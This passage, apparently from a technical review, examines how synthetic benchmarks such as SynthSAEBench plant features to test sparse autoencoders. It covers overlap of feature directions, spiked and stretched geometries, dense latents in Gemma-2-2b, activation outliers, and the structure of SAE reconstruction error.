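| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

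In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken over part of the "a" direction. The largest SAE had one latent for "a" and one for each longer beginning. But it also had 128 active latents, four times as many, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 too. The number of active latents therefore seems to matter more here than dictionary size.

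This helps reconcile the results with *A is for Absorption*, which found more absorption in larger SAEs. Both studies found that allowing more active latents reduces absorption, and Peng and colleagues increased that number along with dictionary size. The two studies also used different kinds of model. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on activations inside a language model.

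A search of the largest Gemini SAE for parent and child latents found 114,762 pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. To qualify, a parent had to be active on roughly 70% or more of the child's texts, and a child could have several parents. In SynthSAEBench, a child has only one parent and never fires without it. The generator would be closer to these latents if it allowed several parents and let a child occasionally fire without one of them. It is harder to say how often to allow such exceptions, because absorption would make a parent latent stay inactive on some of its child's texts even if the model's own hierarchy had no exceptions.

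## Random and structured feature directions

Every planted feature needs a direction as well as a frequency and strength. Most generators draw directions at random, which makes them nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Trained networks may place some feature directions close together, so an SAE has to separate much more similar directions.

### Why random directions barely overlap

The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors in D dimensions is typically about 1/√D in size, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions. If the first axis is chosen to lie along the first vector, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's D coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D. The squared cosine follows a Beta(1/2, (D−1)/2) distribution exactly, and for large D the cosine is close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D.

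A feature has thousands of neighbours, however, and the closest one is the easiest to confuse it with. The chance that a Gaussian variable lies more than z standard deviations from zero falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). Among N features, about one neighbour lies that far out when this chance is 1/N. Solving for z gives √(2 ln N), so the largest overlap is about

√(2 ln N / D).

For SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features and 768 dimensions, this is √(2 × 9.70/768) ≈ 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 0.15, which comes from the exact distribution. The formula gives a slightly higher value because it keeps only the leading term. Their paper also prints a shortcut, √(ln N / D), which omits the factor of 2 and would give 0.11. The benchmark doesn't use the shortcut, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

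The formula's 0.16 would rise only to 0.19 with a hundred times as many features, and to 0.22 with half as many dimensions.

The benchmark also pushes its random directions apart by reducing the sum of their squared overlaps, but this can lower the sum only slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of N(N − D)/D for that sum. Random directions average N(N − 1)/D, only about 5% higher at the benchmark's size.

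At these sizes, the best possible arrangement of directions has a much smaller largest overlap than a random one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso incorrectly state that the two are essentially the same. In 1,024 dimensions, mathematicians can construct 525,312 directions with no overlap above 1/32, or about 0.03, while the same number of random directions would typically have a largest overlap of about 0.16. A network may never learn such an arrangement, however.

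### A billion features in Gemma-2-2b

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their benchmark is about as crowded as a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would be with a billion features. They assume roughly 2,000 dimensions, but the model has 2,304. For a billion random directions, the exact distribution gives a typical largest overlap of about 0.14 in 2,048 dimensions and 0.13 in 2,304. Their estimate is therefore roughly right, although the benchmark is a little more crowded than the model would be.

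The overlap depends so weakly on the number of features that it is almost no help in estimating how many Gemma has. Matching the benchmark exactly in 2,304 dimensions would take several hundred billion features.

A billion-feature Gemma could be much harder to decompose than the benchmark, even with the same overlap and interference. The interference on a readout grows with the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions. With features of similar relative strength, Gemma would need about 100 active features to match the interference the benchmark has with 34. By the k·ln(N/k) rule, again with a constant of one, recovering 100 active features out of a billion takes about 1,600 dimensions. That is 70% of Gemma's dimensions, compared with 27% for the benchmark.

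### Better reconstruction with worse recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied crowding directly by lowering the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the benchmark's 16,384 features. The formula gives a typical largest overlap of 0.11 at 1,536 dimensions and 0.28 at 256. Every SAE had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25. They used fewer samples in smaller spaces because those SAEs have fewer parameters.

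As crowding increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit SAEs, which reconstructed the data better even though their matched cosine and F1 got worse. Judging the effect of crowding on them by reconstruction alone would therefore be misleading.

The likely reason is that wrong directions can reconstruct much of a vector in a crowded space, as with the SAEs that failed on Korznikov and colleagues' data. By a rough estimate, 25 steps of Matching Pursuit with 4,096 random latents, unrelated to any planted feature, would remove about three quarters of a vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about a fifth in 1,536.

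Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the SAE has no fixed training set to memorise, because the generator keeps producing new samples. They suggest that more expressive encoders in general are prone to it. ConSDL is a counterexample. Like Matching Pursuit, it searches for the best coefficients on each sample, yet it recovered the planted directions in all 16 settings that Choi and colleagues tried. However, ConSDL adjusts all the coefficients together under an L1 penalty, whereas Matching Pursuit selects one latent at a time. Choi and colleagues' data were also less crowded than the 256-dimensional setting, where the k·ln(N/k) rule requires about 210 of the 256 dimensions.

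### Directions learned from words that occur together

To see which directions a network would choose for itself, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained one on features with realistic correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each sample records which of these words appear in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder compresses the 10,000 yes-or-no values, f, into m numbers and then reconstructs them:

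f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction the network has learned for word i. Before the ReLU, its estimate for that word is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ.

The sum in the middle is interference from the other words. If words occurred independently, it would be noise, and the network would do best with small overlaps. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so a positive overlap lets the presence of one word support the estimate for the other.

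Such overlaps also reduce the sum of the squared weights. If every word has its own direction of about unit length, that sum is about 10,000. If the network keeps only the m combinations of words that vary most, the sum is m. A small m and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore both favour overlapping directions. With m = 200, Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters faded at m = 800 but returned with weight decay.

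With m = 1,000, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and words such as "summer" lay near the months they occur with. The network reconstructed the word "Beatles" fairly well in real passages, explaining more than half of its variance, but hardly at all when it was the only active word. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word.

Nearly all planted-feature generators choose firing patterns and directions separately. In SynthSAEBench, two features that fire together are no more likely to have similar directions than any other pair. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that a more realistic generator would link the two choices, although their network only had to reconstruct lists of words, not predict text as a language model does.

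Features that occur together do not always get similar directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When evidence for two classes tended to appear together, the networks made the directions of those classes perpendicular. This is probably because a network that has to compare two active classes cannot treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of correlation depends on what the network is trained to do. A generator would therefore need to account for the training task as well as which features fire together.

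A circle is not always a set of overlapping features, either. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the relative positions of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Its city vectors formed a map, even though no pair of cities appeared more than once. The network had learned two features, one for each coordinate, whose values differ from city to city. Synthetic data that gave each city its own direction would therefore misrepresent this network. Using two coordinates would also misrepresent a network that tracks twelve months, because several months can be present at once.

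### Signs of structure in language models

A 2024 analysis of SAE latents in GPT-2 Small found a coarser structure. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly within a quarter of the dimensions and tended to fire on a narrow range of tokens. The other latents lay mostly in the remaining dimensions, though the boundary was fuzzy. Such a split increases crowding even if the number of features per dimension stays the same. If SynthSAEBench divided its features and dimensions this way, the typical largest overlap would rise from 0.16 to 0.29 in the smaller part and 0.18 in the larger.

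Also in 2024, the interpretability researcher Jake Mendel argued that the superposition hypothesis does not explain the geometry of SAE features. It explains why features must share dimensions, but not why the days of the week form a circle or why related features cluster. If features only needed to be nearly perpendicular, shuffling the directions among them would change nothing. Prieto and colleagues' account explains some of the positions by co-occurrence in the data.

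### Stretched axes

Random directions have no preferred orientation, so every axis is equally important on average. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) tested what happens when some axes are stretched more than others. They were motivated by the last layer of a language model, which turns activations into scores for each possible token and amplifies some directions more than others. In the three small language models they examined, the strongest amplification was 14 to 79 times the weakest.

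Their synthetic data has 16 random feature directions in eight dimensions, with two active in each sample. They stretched the samples, trained TopK SAEs on them, and mapped the learned directions back to the original coordinates to compare them with the 16 true directions.

| Largest stretch ÷ smallest | Matched cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.744 |
| 30 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.506 |

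In eight dimensions, 16 random directions would score roughly 0.5 by this measure, so a stretch of 100 to 1 reduces recovery to about chance. Anyone who knows the stretch factors can undo the stretching, so no information is lost, but it does change the training. At 100 to 1, an error along the most stretched axis adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error along the least stretched one, so training does little to reduce the SAE's errors along the weak axes.

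Unequal penalties in the loss explain only part of the drop in score. In a separate experiment with shorter training, the score was 0.48 on the stretched data, 0.63 after correcting the penalties, and 0.82 after undoing the stretch completely. The encoder therefore also learns less well from stretched inputs.

Undoing a stretch can make recovery worse. When Xiao and Wilson drew the random directions in the stretched space, an SAE trained there scored 0.84, and undoing the stretch before training reduced the score to 0.48. Recovery was best in the coordinates where the directions had been drawn at random. A generator with random directions therefore builds in the assumption that the training coordinates are the right ones, and makes any method that rescales its inputs look worse than it might be on a real model. The generator here is tiny, so the size of the effect may be quite different in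 hundreds of dimensions.

### A part that every direction shares

A spiked model makes all directions similar at once by giving them a common part. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, build each direction as

dⱼ = (√(1−ρ)·uⱼ + √ρ·v) / ‖√(1−ρ)·uⱼ + √ρ·v‖,

where uⱼ is random and private to feature j, and v is the same random vector for all features. In a large space, the private and shared parts are nearly perpendicular, so any two features have a cosine similarity of about ρ. Each has a similarity of about √ρ with v.

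Chaudhry and colleagues planted 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 active on each sample and strengths spread evenly between 1 and 3. At ρ = 0, all the architectures they tested worked reasonably well. At ρ = 0.9, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE were dead with an L0 of 16, and 96.5% with an L0 of 32. In a dictionary of 1,024 latents, 97.7% dead leaves about 24 alive, of which 16 fire on each sample. SAEs with an L1 penalty were unstable, giving either dense codes or almost empty ones. Their own method, which adds a penalty on squared activations and adapts the L1 penalty to each latent, still left 41% of latents dead.

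The way TopK was trained partly explains its result. Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately left out the extra loss term that revives dead latents, so the experiment doesn't show that TopK as people normally use it would lose 95% of its dictionary.

Rewriting the sum of active features also makes the result less surprising. If u and v have length one, each sample is approximately

x ≈ √ρ·(Σ cⱼ)·v + √(1−ρ)·Σ cⱼuⱼ.

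This is the same as a generator with random directions, weaker features, and one extra direction that is active on every sample. At ρ = 0.9, the private part of each feature makes up only a tenth of the feature's squared length. By a rough calculation, variation along v alone accounts for about 41% of the total variance. The TopK SAE with an L0 of 16 explained 47%, so it had learned little beyond the shared direction.

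Nobody knows how similar the features of a real model are to each other. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the overlap between decoder directions in SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3.1 8B. If the directions were random, a latent's closest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. In a TopK SAE with an L0 of about 128, the median similarity to the closest neighbour was 0.10 and the 90th percentile was 0.44. The median is not very informative, because 80% of the latents were dead and their directions may have hardly moved since the start of training. The high values show that many live latents have close neighbours, but the SAE may have produced these by splitting one feature into several latents. The researchers' own method gave a 90th percentile of 0.22 on activations from the same layer.

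### Why cosine scores depend on coherence

In a spiked model, an SAE can get a high nearest cosine without finding any features. A latent along v has a cosine similarity of √ρ with every planted direction, so at ρ = 0.9 that one latent gives the whole dictionary a score of 0.95.

A dictionary that has learned something about each feature may score no higher. Suppose every latent has the right proportion of the shared part, and its private part has a cosine similarity of r with the private part of its feature. The overall similarity is then

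ρ + (1 − ρ)·r.

The table compares the two dictionaries for the values of ρ that Chaudhry and colleagues used, with r = 0.5 for the second.

| ρ | One latent along the shared direction | One latent per feature, private parts half right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The score clearly separates the two at ρ = 0 but not at all at ρ = 0.9, so a rise in the nearest cosine from 0.5 to 0.95 as coherence increases may mean that recovery has collapsed. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered above a cosine of 0.8, which was strict for their random directions, but a latent along v would pass for every feature once ρ exceeds 0.64.

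One-to-one matching rules out the single-latent solution, but the matched cosine can still be inflated. If each latent combines the shared part with a random private part, r is about 0, but the matched cosine is still about 0.9 at ρ = 0.9. When the generator has one shared direction, an experimenter can remove it from both the planted and the learned directions before comparing them, which leaves only r. Clusters and circles have no single part to remove. A more general check is to score a dictionary that matches the overall geometry but contains no information about individual features, and report how much higher the trained SAE scores. The coefficient correlation and F1 also help, because a latent that follows only the shared direction fires on nearly every sample and is a poor detector of any one feature.

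## Directions that are active on almost every token

The generators described so far build each sample from features that are off most of the time, but real activations probably also contain signals that are never off. For example, every token a language model processes has a position in the text, and every next-token prediction has some degree of confidence. If the model stores such a quantity along a direction, that direction is active on every token, with a value that varies. Purely sparse generators leave such directions out. They also tend to leave out two related properties of some real activations: a few directions that hold much of the variance, and a few coordinates that are very large on every token.

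### What a constant bias can supply

Some generators add a constant vector to every sample. An SAE can copy this vector into its own constant offset without using any latents. The offset can't represent a direction whose value changes from token to token, so the SAE needs latents for it.

The constant in SynthSAEBench is also tiny. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give it a length of 0.5, while activations have an average length of 28. By a rough estimate, the planted features themselves average to a vector of length 5, because their strengths are never negative.

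A large constant can ruin training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* measures its size by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary with a standard deviation of 1. In an untrained SAE, a latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate receives +10 from it on every sample and always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and never fires. The expected share of latents that ReLU leaves dead at the start is

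Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and C is about 4.26 for a check on 100,000 samples. That is 0.001% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, a value found in some layers of the protein models AlphaFold3 and ESM3. With TopK, about 98% of latents start out dead in those layers, because the same few latents win on every sample.

The researchers planted features under a constant outlier with γ = 40. The mean nearest cosine was 0.38 with ordinary training and 0.97 when the SAE's offset started at the mean activation. The features were therefore recoverable, but ordinary training moved the offset too slowly. At γ of 30 or more, the offset had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance to the mean after two million training steps. This matters less for language models, because GPT-2's γ is below 1 and the researchers could train SAEs without dead latents on every language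 model they tried.

### What one always-on direction costs

Subtracting the mean does nothing about a direction that varies. Take a sparse generator and add one direction v, with a strength g drawn on every sample from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ:

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢdᵢ + g·v

The SAE needs two latents to represent g, as it does for any strength that can be negative. One has decoder direction v and outputs g when g is positive, and the other has decoder direction −v and outputs −g when g is negative. Exactly one of them fires on every sample, so the direction takes up two latents and adds 1 to L0.

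A single latent would be enough if the offset moved to −3τ·v. The latent would then output g + 3τ, which is negative on only about 0.1% of samples. But its average activation would be about 3τ, compared with a total of 0.8τ for the pair, so the pair incurs a smaller L1 penalty.

For an SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, one such pair uses 0.05% of the latents and 4% of the L0. Fifty pairs would use 2.4% of the latents but need an L0 of 50, twice what the SAE has.

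An SAE with fewer active latents than there are active features will not always use one to represent v. In SynthSAEBench, about 34 features are active per sample, with typical strengths around 4.5. A TopK SAE with 25 active latents should therefore activate one of the pair only when g is above roughly 4.5 or below −4.5. The table gives the resulting firing rates.

| Standard deviation of g | Share of total variance | Samples on which one of the pair fires | Firing rate of each latent |
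|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 3% | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% | 33% |
| 20 | 34% | 82% | 41% |

A signal present on every sample can therefore appear as two latents that each fire on a fifth or a third of samples.

### Dense latents in Gemma-2-2b

Trained SAEs contain latents like these. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. Their figures for layer 25 imply a little over 100 such latents out of 16,384, which together contribute at least ten active latents per token on average. By a rough estimate, SynthSAEBench has only about 15 features that fire this often, and they contribute about 2.5 active features per sample. Those features also switch on and off at fairly steady strengths rather than varying continuously around zero.

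Dense latents tend to come in opposed pairs, as the worked example predicts. Sun and colleagues multiplied the encoder similarity by the decoder similarity for each pair of latents, then scored each latent by its largest product. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

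The researchers then tested what the dense latents represent.

| Signal | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10; position in the text at all depths |
| Current topic | Steering moves the model's continuation towards what the latent marked in that text | Several pairs in the middle layers |
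| Directions with little direct effect on next-token scores | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest output directions | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed share an initial | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | How well membership in this group predicts firing | AUC of about 0.8 for many early latents (0.5 is chance) |
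| First principal component, the direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Usually one opposed pair |

Some latents in the third row affect output entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Removing the information along one of these latents changed entropy far more than doing the same for random latents. Freezing the scaling factor in the model's final normalisation step reduced the effect, so the model probably uses this direction to adjust its confidence.

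The topic latents are odd because their meaning seems to depend on the text. One opposed pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A language model judge compared continuations steered with the best pairs to examples of what each latent had marked. It found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

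Altogether, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features, including ones for commas and line breaks, in a much larger dictionary of 30 million features. That dictionary belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing one activation. Its dense features did not form opposed pairs.

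### Features or by-products of training?

Dense latents might also be a side effect of how SAEs measure sparsity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, so nothing discourages dense latents if they improve reconstruction. They added a penalty on the square of each latent's firing rate and trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Dense latents largely disappeared, and reconstruction was only slightly worse at the same L0.

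This shows that an SAE can do without dense latents, but the model may still have dense signals. Smith and colleagues worry that the penalty may only split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the penalty for a latent with firing rate p is p + p²/0.1. A latent that fires on 50% of tokens gets a penalty of 3.0. If five latents divide those tokens evenly, each fires on 10% of tokens and their total penalty is only 1.0, although together they represent the same thing.

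Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2b, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on the rest. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the SAEs trained without the dense subspace should have learned them too.

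The test therefore locates the cause in a particular part of the activations, but it does not show that this part holds dense features. In the spiked generator of Chaudhry and colleagues, every planted feature is sparse, but the part all the features share behaves like a direction that is active on every sample. An SAE would probably learn dense latents for that direction, and removing the direction would make those latents disappear, as in Gemma. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The control has a weakness too, because the non-dense latents probably accounted for less variance, and in the worked example a direction produces dense latents only if it has high variance.

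Even if the subspace holds dense features, an SAE may be unable to find their directions. Suppose two perpendicular directions carry independent Gaussian signals of equal variance. Rotating both directions within their plane leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no method can tell from the data which pair the experimenter planted. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found something similar in real SAEs, where different random starts gave the same dense subspace but different latents within it. When the planted features include a Gaussian dense part, a test should therefore score how well the SAE recovers its subspace rather than its individual directions.

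### Activations that do not fill the space

Random feature directions spread variance fairly evenly over all dimensions. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench accounts for less than 1% of the total variance. In the genomic model Evo1, by contrast, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, according to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Subtracting the mean from Evo1's activations still left 73% of an SAE's latents dead at the start of training, but rescaling the components to equal variance removed the problem.

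Language models are less extreme, but the outputs of their attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, are noticeably uneven. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this by effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ/Σⱼσⱼ

Here σₖ is proportional to the standard deviation along the k-th principal component. If all the σₖ are equal, the effective rank equals the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90% for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds) and the outputs of MLPs (the other main part of each layer). In Llama 3.1 8B, recovering over 99% of the attention output's contribution to predicting text took 39.1% of its components, while the residual stream required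 96.9%.

Random directions are thus a poor model of attention outputs. They seem to be a better model of the residual stream, but effective rank can be high even when one direction dominates. If one of 768 components had a standard deviation 20 times that of the others, it would account for about a third of the variance, but the effective rank would be 95%.

Low effective rank was also associated with more dead latents. Wang and colleagues therefore initialised all latents inside the high-variance subspace. Together with a different optimiser, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

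### Separating a dense part from a sparse part

A generator could include both kinds of structure by adding a dense term to the sparse sum. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, analysed such a model:

y = Ax + Bu

The columns of A span the dense subspace, and x can have any number of nonzero entries. B is an ordinary dictionary, and u has at most s nonzero entries. If A and B are known, one can separate the parts in three steps:

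1. Project y onto the directions perpendicular to every column of A. This removes Ax completely.
2. Find the sparse u that explains what is left, using the projected columns of B.
3. Subtract Bu from y. The remainder is Ax.

Tasissa and colleagues combine these steps by minimising ‖Ax‖² + ‖u‖₁ over all pairs that reproduce y exactly. For a unique answer, the dense subspace must not overlap with the span of the sparse features, and this has to hold for any two candidate sets together because nobody knows in advance which features are active. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the dense direction is (0, 1), the features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and one feature is active. The vector (3, 4) could then be the first feature at strength 3 plus a dense part of 4, or the second at strength 5 with no dense part. With hundreds of dimensions and few dense directions, random features rarely cause this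 ambiguity. The projection also shrinks features only slightly, since removing 50 of 768 dimensions takes away about 6.5% of a random feature's squared length.

Robust PCA, a related method, works without being given the dense subspace. It splits a whole data matrix into a low-rank matrix and a sparse one by penalising the singular values of the first and the absolute values of the entries of the second. Most entries of the sparse matrix must be zero, but a planted feature with a random direction changes nearly every coordinate when it fires, so robust PCA does not suit these data without a dictionary. Tasissa and colleagues' autoencoder learns both A and B. On natural images, A captured the smooth, low-frequency content and B the fine detail, and using both removed noise better than sparse coding alone.

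### The missing planted test

Few, and perhaps no, planted tests deliberately give an SAE a varying dense part. The generators in Korznikov and colleagues' paper and in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* contain only sparse features. Tasissa and colleagues simulated dense and sparse parts together, but they supplied both dictionaries, so the method only had to find the coefficients. Choi and colleagues' generator accidentally makes some features always active, but their strengths vary by only about a quarter of the mean, so much of their contribution is constant.

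A direct test would add a few dozen always-on directions to an existing benchmark and measure how well SAEs still recover the sparse features. It would need one run at the original L0 and another with L0 raised by the number of dense directions, because otherwise a drop in recovery might only mean that the dense directions had used up the active latents. Repeating Sun and colleagues' retraining procedure on these data and on spiked data would show whether its results can distinguish a dense feature from a component that many sparse features share.

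## Noise and the part a dictionary leaves unexplained

Even a large SAE does not reproduce real activations exactly. Researchers often call the missing part noise, but they also use the word for two other things.

Added noise is the ε in the generator's formula, a new random vector that the experimenter draws for each sample, usually from a Gaussian. Interference, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call "superposition noise", comes from overlapping feature directions and needs no separate term in the formula. SAE error is the activation minus its reconstruction, so it depends on the SAE as well as the data. Someone who knew every active feature could calculate the interference and subtract it, but could not do the same for added noise.

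Many generators, including SynthSAEBench and those of Korznikov et al. and Choi et al., have interference but no added noise. The generator in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* sums five of 100 features and adds only a constant vector. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) tests a training algorithm on plain sums of three vectors from a set of 4,096 random Gaussian vectors in 128 dimensions.

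An SAE can have a large error even on data generated without noise. On SynthSAEBench, for example, the SAEs have too few latents to represent all the features, so thousands of missing features contribute to their error. But without added noise, a complete dictionary with the right coefficients would explain all of the variance. Nobody knows whether any dictionary could do this for a real model's activations.

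### The same noise, spread out or concentrated

The effect of added noise depends on its direction as well as its size. Activations in SynthSAEBench have a total variance of roughly 784. Suppose an experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the 768 coordinates. The noise has a total variance of 768 × 0.25 = 192, so an SAE that recovered every feature and none of the noise would have an explained variance of

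784/(784 + 192) ≈ 80%.

This noise lowers the score without moving the best dictionary. It has the same variance, 0.25, along every direction, so tilting a latent away from its feature would capture no extra noise. An active latent spent on a noise direction would reduce the squared error by only 0.25 on average, while one spent on a feature firing at strength 4.5 would reduce it by about 20. (The ceiling is slightly soft. If the SAE fitted the strengths of 34 active features to the noisy sample, they would absorb about 34 × 0.25 = 8.5 of the noise variance and raise the score to 81%.)

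Suppose instead that the same total variance lies in just five directions, with 38.4 in each. An SAE that represented only the features would still score 80%, but it could score higher by representing the noise. With a standard deviation of 6.2 along each direction, the noise would compete with features for active latents, as an always-on direction does.

Latents can reconstruct a concentrated component without pointing along it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for data in which every sample is a multiple a·v of a single direction v. Suppose two latents are tilted away from v by the same angle θ, on opposite sides. If both fire at a/(2 cos θ), their sideways parts cancel and the reconstruction is perfect. Another two latents cover negative values of a. The construction works for any angle below 90°, so infinitely many TopK dictionaries have zero error.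 At 60°, each latent fires at strength a, and removing one leaves an error with the same length as the original vector.

An L1 penalty would discourage the tilt, because the total activation, a/cos θ, is smallest when θ is zero. TopK has no such penalty, but when an SAE has too few active latents, it still benefits from using one aligned latent instead of two tilted ones.

### Planted tests with added noise

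Vompa includes added noise in its theory and its experiments. When an encoder reads a feature's strength by projection, the reading contains both this noise and interference. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the more there is of one, the less of the other it takes to make the reading unreliable.

Vompa planted 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with up to about 50 active, and trained SAEs both without noise and with noise at a tenth of the signal's power. The SAEs used TopK, Matching Pursuit or IHT. IHT is a new method that starts from TopK's estimate and repeatedly corrects it using the part of the sample not yet reconstructed.

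Noise with a tenth of the signal's power has little effect on a simple projection. If the signal has squared length P, interference gives an inactive feature's reading a variance of about P/128, and the noise adds only 0.1P/128, which raises the standard deviation by about 5%. Noise matters more to a method that removes the interference. With ten active features, the noise alone has a standard deviation of about 0.10 along each direction, which is as large as the weakest strength the generator allows. The weakest firings would therefore be hard to detect even without interference.

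In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether several language models could share one dictionary. They planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, and added noise that limited how much variance an SAE could explain. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts better than separate SAEs did, with the largest gain in the narrowest model. This may be because noise differs between models while the concepts do not. The test compared ways of sharing a dictionary rather than noise levels, so it doesn't show how quickly recovery declines as noise increases.

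### The structure of real SAE error

SAE error has a great deal of structure, so Gaussian noise is not a reasonable stand-in for it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

One map predicted the squared length of the error from the activation and explained 70% to 95% of the variance in most cases, though less in the first and last few layers. Another map predicted the whole error vector and explained 15% to 72% of the variance. Shrinkage in the SAEs' reconstructions, which were about 10% too short, cannot account for the result, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

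A linear map could predict part of the error even if the error were pure noise, because the activation includes that noise. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in every direction, the best linear map would explain a fifth of the noise's variance. The 72% figure therefore suggests that much of the error lies in directions that the SAE hardly reconstructs. The result for length is harder to explain as noise. For independent Gaussian noise of constant size, the squared length is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the activation, so a linear map would explain none of its variance.

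Missing features would make the error's length predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, and feature i always fires at strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. A probe whose direction is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, gives exactly that number. Overlapping directions and varying strengths make the prediction less accurate, but it can still be fairly good.

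Engels and colleagues split the error vector into linear error, which the map predicts, and nonlinear error, which it doesn't. In the middle layers they studied, linear error shrank as SAEs gained latents at a fixed L0, while nonlinear error stayed about the same. This fits the idea that linear error contains features that larger SAEs learn. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error. Latents learned from linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test than those learned from nonlinear error. These differences are modest, so the split doesn't cleanly separate features from everything else.

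Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. With the dictionary frozen, a better search for coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

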